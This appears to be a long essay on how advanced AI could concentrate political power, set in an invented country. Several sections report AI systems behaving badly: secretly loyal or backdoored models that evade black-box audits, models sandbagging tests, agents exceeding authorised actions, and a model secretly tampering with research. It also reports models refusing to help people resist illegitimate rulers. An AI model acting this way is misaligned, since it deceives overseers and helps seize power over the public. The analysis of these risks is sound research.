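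Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender tested a modern version of the idea in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017). They used climate and soil to identify where farmers stood to gain most from irrigation, rather than comparing how many canals countries had, because despots might build more canals. Countries whose agriculture depended on irrigation score about six points lower on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Dry countries differ in other ways, and many have oil, but the researchers found a similar pattern between regions of the same country.

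Their explanation differs from Wittfogel's. They think irrigation let landowners in dry areas monopolise water and good land, which made them rich enough to oppose democracy later. In support, they find that land is more unequally divided where farming depends on irrigation. These landowners controlled a resource that farmers could not copy or find elsewhere. They also lived near it, and many could call on armed men to protect it.

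Archaeologists and anthropologists have disputed much of Wittfogel's version. Robert McCormick Adams's surveys of Mesopotamia suggested that early irrigation was mostly small and local, and that the great royal canals came after states had formed. Large waterworks can also be run without a despot. In Bali, associations of farmers have shared water across whole valleys for centuries, coordinating planting through a network of temples.

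There is also evidence that farmers sometimes wanted a government because they needed canals. *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), by Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring, studies what happened in ancient southern Iraq when rivers changed course. Places that lost their river became more likely to join a state, get a canal and pay tribute. Supplying water led to authority there because someone had to organise the digging, divide the water among neighbours and collect resources for maintenance. An AI company could provide an equally vital service without doing any of this for its users.

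### Influence that nobody notices

Suppose Tarn secretly adjusts the advice its system gives to Halvia's ministers so that they keep electricity cheap for data centres. This is not coercion by Tilly's definition, because the ministers know of no threat. Lazar would still call it power over them, since a person can exercise power by shaping what others believe or by removing options without telling them. A model that refuses a request also governs its users in a small way, without any penalty, by making the forbidden act impossible within that system.

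Small effects on beliefs can decide a close election. If sixteen million Halvians vote for president and the two candidates are tied, each expects eight million votes. If Tarn's system makes every voter half a percentage point more likely to choose the first candidate, she can expect 8.08 million and her opponent 7.92 million. Tarn would have decided who became president, but it would hold no authority itself. The new president would command the police, and she could send them to Tarn's offices if she found out what it had done or changed her mind about the company.

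To settle a dispute, a ruler has to tell both sides that his decision is final. Someone whose influence is secret cannot do this in their own name, but they can use the authority of someone else's office. After Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith decided which matters reached him and passed on his answers. Officials followed instructions that they believed came from the president. An AI system that drafted a president's orders could gain similar influence, but only for as long as people believed the orders were his.

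Hidden persuasion could also prepare the way for open rule. A belief that a ruler is entitled to command can support his authority even if the belief was planted. If Tarn spent years convincing Halvians that elected politicians were hopeless and that only Tarn could run the country, many might obey when it later announced that it was in charge, though it would still need a way to deal with those who didn't.

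### When capability would become coercion

Tilly's distinction between the accumulation and concentration of force also applies to AI. Suppose Tarn owns 90,000 of the 100,000 advanced chips in Halvia. Three years later it has 180,000, but the army, the banks and the provinces have bought so many that the national total is 600,000. Tarn's capability has doubled, while its share has fallen from 90% to 30%. Like the emperor with the five governors, Tarn was dominant partly because everyone else had so little. Its rivals can now use their own systems to repair their software and plan against Tarn.

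Throughout this period, armed force in Halvia could remain with the army and police. AI capability and coercion are separate, and either can be concentrated while the other is spread out. Robotic forces would bring them together. The following invented figures count one unit as a force able to hold one town:

| Stage | Human units | Machine units | Share held by whoever commands all the machines |
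|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Machines help | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Machines do most of the work | 40 | 160 | 80% |

In the last row, Halvia has twice as much force as before, and one person could control four-fifths of it. That person might be the president, a general or a Tarn engineer who can send the machines new instructions. If each of the four regional commands had the only keys to 40 machine units, none of them would hold more than 20% of the country's force. For a given number of machines, the distribution of the keys determines how concentrated the force is. Who holds the keys would also matter in a coup by an automated army.

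Robotic forces could also reduce a ruler's need for acceptance, which has always spared rulers a great deal of enforcement. If 1% of Halvia's thirty million people refuse an order each year, and an officer can deal with 50 cases a year, the ruler needs 6,000 officers. If half the population refuses, he needs 300,000, about three times as many police as a European country of that size usually employs. He would have trouble paying so many officers and even more trouble trusting them. But if one machine could find and punish 5,000 people a year, 3,000 machines would be enough to deal with half the population.

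Coercing a population with AI would require much more than a capable model. Drones have become one of the main weapons in Ukraine, but people still build, launch and repair them, and usually choose their targets. A machine that patrols a Halvian village needs power, spare parts and protection from jamming. Until other machines can replace the people who provide these, those people could refuse to continue.

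## Could AI let a few people rule without the cooperation of many?

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers in a country of sixteen million people. On October 9 about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but local officials could not get a clear order from Berlin and held these forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

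Even a police state depends on people who may not cooperate. Soldiers have to be willing to fire, clerks have to draw up the arrest lists, and generals have to choose not to seize power themselves. AI that obeyed a dictator could end this dependence, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out.

### Why officers watch one another

The need for cooperation is easiest to see in a military coup, where a few plotters have to win over an army within hours. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh (2014) studied why some coups succeed, partly through 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to a Lawfare review of the book, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000.

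Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers who pick the losing side may go to prison or die, so each tries to work out whom the rest will support. Singh rejects the idea that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or a sort of election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

Suppose a colonel asks one of Halvia's four regional commanders to join a coup. If it fails, having joined will cost the commander F, perhaps his life. If it succeeds, having stayed loyal will cost him S, perhaps his career. He does better by joining if p, the chance of success, is high enough:

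p > F / (F + S)

If F is 9 and S is 3, a commander has to think the coup is more than 75% likely to succeed before he will join. His opinion of the president matters little if his own choice won't decide the result. The other three commanders are making the same calculation, so all four might join or all four might stay loyal, and a rumour could determine which.

Plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact". A review in Australian Outlook notes that high-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably because generals control more of what other officers hear. In July 2016 Turkish plotters, mostly acting outside the chain of command, forced a state television presenter to announce that the army had taken over. Soon afterwards President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call, senior generals said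 they had not joined, and by morning the coup had collapsed. But high-ranking plotters can also fail. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they hesitated, state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and they gave up within three days.

### How AI could replace the supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in detail that AI could free plotters from needing the cooperation of many people. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that a company in 2030 might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a system that thought as efficiently as a human brain, each working about five times as many hours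 as a person.

Their first concern is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. They do not expect this by default, since lawmakers and the public would press for machines that obey the law. They worry more that a military might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A president could argue that he is the commander-in-chief, and in a war few people would want to delay deployment while lawyers worked out the details. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legality to its human operators. Robots that could refuse a general's orders would be new, and generals might object to them.

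Loyalty could also be secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a company executive, an official or a foreign state, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. In the case that worries Forethought most, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the company's AI designs robots for the army. Nobody but him needs to know about the plan at any stage.

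The third concern is that a few people could get exclusive access to the strongest AI. Rising costs, a long lead by one developer or a government merger of all the projects could leave fewer organisations with it. Fewer people inside those organisations could have access too. Many employees of AI companies now use models with few safety restrictions because their work requires it. If AI did the research, they would lose their jobs and their access, while an executive could insist on keeping his access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could gain power over a government without planning to, if the government came to depend on the company's AI for critical operations.

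These advantages would help someone take power in different ways:

| Advantage | Possible route to power in Halvia | What would have to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | The president orders the army's robots to close parliament | Robots that replace soldiers and put his orders above the law |
| Secretly loyal AI | Tarn's chief executive takes over robots that Tarn's AI designed | The same robots, with a loyalty that no test detects |
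| Exclusive access to hacking | A minister disables some of the army's robots and commands the rest | Robots with shared flaws and a large lead in hacking |
| Exclusive access to weapons research | Tarn's chief executive secretly builds an army of drones | Automated factories and a large lead in weapons design |
| Exclusive access to strategy | The president spies on opponents, prosecutes them selectively and eventually dissolves parliament | Much better political advice than his opponents have, but no robots |

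The advantages also reinforce one another. An executive with the best research AI could give models secret loyalties that nobody else had the skill to find, and could tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate its abilities.

AI might also make ordinary coups easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup already has broad support. The plotters still need the officers to go along, but the hacked adviser gives them a very effective way to create Singh's "fact", the shared belief that the coup will succeed.

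### What exists already

Forethought says all these risks depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Part of that gap has since closed, mostly inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model, but they see little of the work. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

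Governments already use the technology. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, military personnel use frontier models on classified networks and to support targeting in operations. If AI did much of the surveillance, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes, a modern secret police would need far fewer than 90,000 employees. Developers have also started to restrict access to their most dangerous models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, although hundreds of people at several organisations could use it.

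The largest gap is in robotics, because no army has machines that can replace its infantry, guard a parliament and repair one another. Nobody has shown that AI can outmaneuver a country's politicians either, or that a secretly loyal model can decide for itself when to help its principal and go unnoticed for several years. Surveillance and selective prosecution are the closest to feasible today, because an elected leader could begin with existing software and human officials.

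### Planting a loyalty and finding it

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to have a crude secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of those where the user's views did not fit, and at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain.

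The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models, without examining their internal workings. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor did not know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of technique and model exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. When tampered examples made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations that an AI monitor rated most suspicious had been tampered with. When they made up about 3%, one of the three conversations rated most suspicious had been.

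The experiment tested a narrow behaviour with small samples and fairly small models. The loyalty also appeared less reliably when an automated auditor held longer, less predictable conversations. Auditors who can study a model's internals may do better, since earlier researchers found some other hidden behaviours that way. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a government could not rule out a secret loyalty just by interviewing a model before buying it.

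A low detection rate matters less if auditors can try many times. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that only a few people could plausibly be the object of a model's secret loyalty: about 25 national leaders, senior officials and company heads, or up to 2,000 people if the list includes technical insiders. Auditors could test a model on each name. If a technique worked one time in ten and the attempts were independent, thirty tries would expose the loyalty 96% of the time. A better-hidden loyalty would take far more tries, and questioning might never expose some loyalties.

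A model can also favour someone without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Looking up an opinion is very far from helping with a coup, but Grok 4 was a deployed product that millions of people could use.

### Would today's models refuse?

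A would-be ruler who could not retrain a model would have to rely on one trained by others. In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether five leading models would help, using 138 scenarios such as building a system to identify protest organisers. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 went along with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest of six levels, he asked for routine changes to software whose code showed it was meant for repression, and all five models did almost everything he asked. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of their scores against human ratings.

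The result at the hardest level is the most worrying, because a government could divide up repression in much the same way. It could ask one copy of a model to fix a database and another to speed up a search, without ever having to ask for help building a police state. Human bureaucracies have often split up work that few clerks would have agreed to do as a whole.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests about power, a third of which were for help in taking power from somebody else. The models refused 23.6% of those. Reassuringly, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser would be an individual to 41.3% when it would be a whole society. The overall rate is harder to judge, because the requests mentioned no improper means, and helping someone compete for a rival's job may be reasonable. The researchers also sent each request as a single message and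 switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

Operators can easily weaken this resistance. In *AuAu* (2026), a simple authoritarian instruction at the start greatly increased the authoritarian tendencies of 15 of 17 models. Hall acknowledges that his test covers only what the public can use. The head of an AI company could change the model itself.

A model that refuses to help break rules might refuse to help plan a coup, but if the coup succeeds, it might also help the new rulers by refusing to assist the resistance. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including those of an illegitimate authority. A follow-up based on Hall's scenarios, described in the newsletter Philosophy of Computing (*Blind Refusal*, 2026), again found models too deferential to authority, whatever its source.

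### Putting the check back

Forethought proposes several safeguards, beginning with AI that follows the law even when its commander tells it not to. Such AI would refuse a blatantly illegal order, but a coup often starts with a dispute about what the law is. Suppose a president declares an emergency and dissolves parliament, and the supreme court rules the decree void. Robots trained to obey the law would need a rule about whose decision counts. If the rule favored the court, anyone plotting a coup would have a strong reason to take control of the court first. Forethought admits it does not know how AI should handle such cases. It also suggests a simpler rule that would bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own country's citizens.

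Buying robots from several suppliers would make it much less likely that one person controls all of them, but more likely that someone controls some of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has corrupted any given supplier's AI. If Halvia's army buys all its robots from Tarn, there is a 5% chance that a plotter controls them all. If it buys a third from each of three unrelated suppliers, that chance falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that a plotter controls at least a third of the robots rises from 5% to 14%.

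The calculation assumes that the suppliers' problems are independent, which would be false if one foreign state had infiltrated all three suppliers or if all three had used Tarn's AI to design their robots. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends having models from different companies check each other's work, but predicts that one company will eventually pull so far ahead that no other company's models could check its models properly.

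An army could also divide command of the machines. Forethought suggests giving each officer a small group of machines, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. If twenty officers each had a one-in-ten chance of refusing an illegal order, and decided independently, all twenty would obey only 12% of the time. With two officers, both would obey 81% of the time. Real officers would watch one another, as Singh describes, so they would be more likely to obey or refuse together, but a plotter would still have to persuade them.

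Audits and divided command both depend on leaders leaving them in place. Forethought responds that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would not set out to remove a dozen safeguards but might act if an opportunity arose. This is plausible, and it makes early, routine precautions more valuable than they look. But a determined president who controlled his party and the courts could probably remove most of these safeguards.

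A plotter also has to trust his AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues stress that developers cannot guarantee that their AI agents will act as intended, and in 2026 agents at leading companies did more than their operators had authorised. In tests that Anthropic describes, one model secretly tampered with research work and disclosed this only when questioned directly. Such unreliability might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead. Forethought warns that AI with hidden aims of its own could help him seize power and then displace him.

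### Taking the capital is not ruling the country

In each of Forethought's five imagined coups, the plotters end up in charge of a whole country. In Halvia, robots might seize parliament, the television stations and Tarn's data centre in one night, but twelve governors and their police would still be in the provinces the next morning. The new ruler would need them to collect taxes and keep order, unless he had enough machines to do that work.

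Forethought notes that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup to succeed, provided that the rest of the army stayed out of it. According to Singh, the rest stayed out because they believed the coup had already won. This may not carry over to armies of machines. A general who wants to resist a coup today has to wonder whether his troops will follow him. If he commanded thirty units of obedient robots, he would know they would follow him, and a false announcement on television would not make them desert. Obedient machines could therefore make resisters as confident as plotters, and a coup might look much more like a battle, which Singh says it usually isn't.

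The effect depends on how many people command the machines. One person who commands them all does not have to coordinate with anyone. If five people each command some of them, they still have to guess what the others will do, but each can start a war without the agreement of thousands of soldiers.

### When a coup half succeeds

In July 1936 a group of Spanish generals rose against the elected government. They took a large part of the country but failed in Madrid and Barcelona, and the army and police split between the two sides. The government kept the gold reserves and much of the industry. The rebels had the professional troops in Morocco, and German and Italian planes helped carry them to the mainland. The war lasted almost three years and left one man, Francisco Franco, in control of all of Spain.

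In October 2021, Sudan's two main armed forces, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, jointly removed the civilians from government. The Rapid Support Forces had their own commander and gold business. In April 2023 the two forces began fighting each other. By 2025 the army had recaptured the capital, while the paramilitaries had set up a rival government in the west.

Suppose command of Halvia's robots and soldiers is split in a similar way. The president has 80 units and each of the four regional commanders has 30. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model in 1916 for battles in which every unit can fire on every enemy unit. If side A wins against side B, its remaining strength is:

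√(A² − eB²)

Here e is the effectiveness of each of B's units relative to each of A's. If e is 1, the president can beat the four commanders one after another and have 53 units left, but he loses if they combine their 120 units. Each commander would rather the others did the fighting, so they face a coordination problem of their own.

If bunkers and jamming make defending units four times as effective (e = 4), the president beats the first commander but has only 53 units left and loses to the second. If he foresees this, he may leave the commanders alone, and each would keep his region, as lords with castles once did. The commanders might all prefer a bargain to a war, but they would have to judge one another's strength, which is harder with software than with tanks because software is easier to hide.

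Winning a battle does not settle who can keep fighting. As with earlier commanders who kept their armies, much depends on who pays, and machines also need chips, spare parts and software updates. The likely results look like this:

| Result | Who commands the machines | Who controls money, parts and software |
|---|---|---|
| One person rules the whole country | One person, who can also disable any machines that others hold | The same person |
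| The coup fails and the constitution survives | Several commanders, most of whom obey the same court or parliament | National institutions that the plotters have not captured |
| Civil war, then one ruler | Rivals, one of whom can defeat the others in turn | Mostly one side, which can replace its losses faster |
| Partition | Rivals who can each defend their own territory | Each rival within his own territory, or with a foreign supplier |

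Control of AI could therefore hold a country together or help it split. If every robot in Halvia needed daily instructions from Tarn's data centre, whoever held the building could stop a regional commander without a battle. If each commander had his own copy of the weights, enough chips and a repair plant, the president would lose that advantage, and a plotter would gain much less by seizing the data centre.

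## What happens when a government's revenue stops depending on its people?

Machines that replaced soldiers and officials would take away people's chance to refuse an order. Automation could also take away the more everyday leverage people have because governments depend largely on taxes from their work. A government that could collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies might have less reason to honour existing concessions to its people, or to offer new ones like those European kings made in order to raise taxes.

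### Two versions of the argument

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that states, companies and other large organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government that taxes engineers has a reason to build universities. If AI did engineering more cheaply, the universities would stop paying for themselves. Drago and Laine compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work.

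They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. AI would not run out, and it could eventually do those jobs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, covering the economy and culture as well as the state. They think governments may stay responsive less because people vote than because governments cannot function without people's labour, taxes and compliance. This dependence could end without anyone plotting to end it, because companies and states that kept humans in charge of everything would fall behind those that didn't, and companies that grew rich from automation would use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

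The two accounts differ most on who ends up in control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a small number of people do, at least for a while, so authority becomes more concentrated. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top could lose control. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. A state could then have a complete monopoly on force while hardly any humans decided how to use it.

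Drago and Laine expect most people to become poor unless something changes the incentives. Kulveit and colleagues think people might instead stay comfortable for a long time while losing influence, though they also describe a worse case in which people cannot afford food or land.

Both accounts assume that AI will replace most human work. So far, workers have kept their place in the economy. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped halfway, people might keep much of their leverage. In one simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and collapse only shortly before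 machines can do everything.

### Halvia's budget before and after

Suppose Halvia collects 300 billion crowns a year in taxes and 15 million of its people work. Some years later AI does most of the work, only 3 million people have jobs, and Tarn and two newer competitors make most of the country's profits. The budget might change like this, in billions of crowns:

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
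|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 180 | 20 |
| Taxes on consumer spending | 75 | 40 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 5 | 220 |
| Other taxes | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

AI companies now supply 73% of government revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of Saudi Arabia's revenue at 75%, and the average share from all corporate taxes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 11.5% in 2022.

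A month-long strike by every worker would have cost the treasury 15 billion crowns in wage taxes in the old Halvia, but would cost it 1.7 billion in the new one. If Tarn pays half of the AI companies' taxes, it could cost the treasury 9.2 billion by missing one monthly payment, more than a five-month strike by all the remaining workers would.

The government also gains the power to withhold people's income. Suppose it pays 10,000 crowns a year to each of the 12 million people who have lost their jobs, or 120 billion in total. If they spend it all and a fifth of what they spend is tax, 24 billion of the 40 billion from consumer taxes is money the government itself paid out. Jailing a protester with an average job used to cost the treasury 12,000 crowns a year in wage tax, whereas jailing an unemployed one and stopping his payments now saves it 10,000, before the cost of the prison. Kulveit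 and colleagues warn that redistribution can have this side effect, relieving poverty but giving the state economic leverage over the people it supports.

Halvians would still have votes. Alaska has no state income tax for residents to withhold in protest, and it pays each of them a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment.

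In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar doubts that elections would always be enough. If AI changed the economy very fast, a vote every few years might come too late to matter, and lobbying and misinformation could distort it. In her invented scenario, AI companies supply most American federal revenue by 2032. When the president tries to block a merger between two of them, economic models produced by the companies' own AI predict disaster, and he gives up the attempt.

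### Does oil income keep autocrats in power?

Oil gives some governments a large income that takes few workers to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested its effect on democracy in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its fuel exports as a share of its economy. He then checked whether those exports predicted the country's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, income per head, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership.

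A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled about 45% of the economy, lost 1.5 points. A country equally reliant on other minerals lost 2.1 points. Food and other farm exports showed no such effect. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them rather than the government. Oil also had a larger effect in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people discovered oil worth $10 billion a year, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if its average income had been $800 and 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

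Ross also tested whether oil weakens democracy because people who pay little tax make fewer demands. If so, democracy should be weaker where taxes supply less of the government's revenue, and he found that it was. A tax share 50 percentage points lower went with a democracy score about one point lower, and allowing for taxes made the estimated effect of oil 17% smaller. But the link disappeared when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier, which counts somewhat against the view that taxation builds up people's bargaining power over generations. His measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages. By that measure Halvia's second budget would look much like its first, so the test cannot show whether it matters who pays.

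Oil could help autocrats in other ways. Ross found that governments that spent more were less democratic, perhaps because the spending bought support, and that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces. A government could also use income from AI to buy support and fund its armed forces.

None of these comparisons can rule out that Saudi Arabia would have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, oil no longer had a clear effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to follow countries before and after they became rich in resources. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic, and concluded that resources might have harmed democracy in only eight of 53 countries that relied on them.

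Andersen and Ross (*The Big Oil Change*, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 worth per person a year, and five times as often as those producing at least $500 worth. The post-1980 effect remained when they compared countries with their own past. They also noted that most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but that countries without oil had progressed much more over the same years.

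Some researchers think oil began to matter politically when governments got hold of the money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies took most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. The timing fits well, but the wave of democratisation that followed was strongest in Latin America and eastern Europe, while many of the biggest oil exporters were in the Middle East, so oil may not fully explain why the exporters democratised less. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy.

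Oil money has probably helped existing autocrats stay in power since about 1980. This is only weak evidence that AI income would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. Ross himself notes that large oil discoveries did no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

### Why Oman built clinics

Autocrats with similar resource revenue can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each kept the same ruler for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

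Eibl and Hertog think autocrats spend oil money on the public when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a serious rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but are not reassured by it. A ruler who provides welfare out of fear can withdraw it once he feels safe, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. Halvians living on government payments would then depend mainly on their right to vote, or on the ruler's goodwill.

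### When the same income starts a war

Government revenue that does not come from the population can also attract rivals. Lei and Michaels (2014), in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, studied discoveries since 1946 of fields with at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil. Nobody can predict exactly when a search will succeed, so the timing of discoveries is partly random. On average, a discovery raised oil production and exports per person by up to half and made internal armed conflict 5 to 8 percentage points more likely. The increase in conflict was larger in countries that had experienced a war or coup in the previous ten years.

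Other researchers have found weaker links between oil and war. Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, summarising a later review by Ross, reports that oil is linked to the outbreak of violent conflict only in low- and middle-income countries, and only under certain conditions.

The same kind of income seems to keep some rulers in power and help start wars against others. In *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (2006), the political scientist Richard Snyder argued that the outcome depends on who controls extraction. He studied resources that people can extract with simple tools, such as river diamonds and opium. If private actors alone control extraction, the ruler has little money to govern with and rebels can easily finance themselves. If the ruler controls it, or shares control with private actors, the income can pay for order, though often under a dictator.

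In Sierra Leone in the 1970s, President Siaka Stevens shared the diamond trade with merchants and politicians who supported him. The arrangement broke down under his successor, the government ran out of money, and the rebels who started a civil war in 1991 financed themselves partly with diamonds. In Burma, by contrast, opium had paid for rebellions for decades, but from 1989 the military government made ceasefires with many of the armed groups. It let them keep trading opium and encouraged them to invest their profits in the legal economy, where the generals could take a share.

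Snyder's explanation fits both countries, but he chose them because they were puzzling, and two cases cannot show how often it holds. Burma's order also proved fragile, as a 2021 coup led to civil war across much of the country.

### Who would collect the income from AI?

AI today is like oil before the 1970s in that private companies own the business and keep most of the profit. A government becomes a rentier only if it can capture a large part of that profit, which may be difficult because an AI company's most valuable asset is a set of files.

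In the later budget, Tarn makes a profit of 220 billion crowns in Halvia and pays half of it in tax. Suppose it transfers ownership of its weights to a subsidiary in a country with low taxes, then pays that subsidiary 180 billion a year to use them. Its taxable profit in Halvia falls to 40 billion and its tax bill from 110 billion to 20 billion. The same machines still run in the same buildings, but the government has lost 30% of its revenue. The Western oil companies did something similar when they set the prices at which their own subsidiaries traded with one another.

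The government could instead tax things that are harder to move, such as the electricity a data centre uses or sales to Halvian customers. Tarn cannot move a data centre quickly, but it could build the next one abroad. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that this kind of competition will discourage governments from taxing AI companies enough to support everyone else. A country with no AI companies or data centres would be worse off, because it would lose its wage taxes and could replace them only by taxing sales. It would be a poor state rather than a rentier one, and might struggle to pay its police.

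Snyder's question about who controls the business has different answers for hardware and software. Like a deep mine, a data centre needs a lot of capital, and a government can guard and tax it. Copied weights are more like river diamonds, since many people can use them. But a rebel can sell a diamond at the world price, while someone who runs an open-weight model has to compete with everyone else who downloaded it. Much of the income would therefore probably go to whoever owned the chips and the power supply. Armed groups that wanted a steady income from AI would have to capture these and keep them running, or take a share of the income from the company that ran them.

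The location of the data centres would then matter a great deal. If most of Halvia's data centres stood in one province with cheap hydroelectric power, its governor could ask the AI companies to pay their taxes to him. If they agreed, he would no longer need the national treasury to pay his police.

Something like this happened in the Congo in July 1960, when the copper-mining province of Katanga declared independence days after the country became independent from Belgium. The Belgian company that ran the mines paid its taxes to the breakaway government, which used the money to maintain an army with foreign officers and mercenaries. Katanga held out until United Nations troops ended the secession in January 1963.

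### Norway and Botswana

Some countries have received large resource incomes without becoming dictatorships or falling into civil war. Norway discovered its first big oil field in 1969. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press, according to the economist Steinar Holden, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes. The government puts its oil income into a fund, worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and tries to spend only the expected return. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

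Botswana is a harder test, because it was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966. Prospectors found its first big diamond deposit the following year. Tswana chiefs had long discussed important decisions at public assemblies, and the new country already had an elected parliament. President Seretse Khama's government transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the nation, although the deposit lay on his own tribe's land. The government then went into business with the diamond company De Beers, which Snyder would call joint control.

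In 1995 Botswana's mineral exports equalled 35% of its economy, the highest share in Ross's data. His estimates imply that this should have lowered its score by about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. Yet Botswana has held competitive elections since independence. One party won all of them until 2024, when a slump in diamond sales helped the opposition win. The president accepted defeat.

Norway and Botswana both had elections and a working government before their resource income arrived, and both put that income under national control early. A country expecting a lot of income from AI could copy this by deciding in advance who will collect it, who may spend it and what each citizen is entitled to. Drago and Laine support stronger democratic institutions but think that these alone would not be stable, so they also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.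 The two cases don't show whether Drago and Laine are right, because both governments have always needed human workers, officials and soldiers, and oil provides only about 30% of Norwegian state revenue, according to *The Intelligence Curse*.

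## Who prevails when a company controls the AI and the state controls the armed force?

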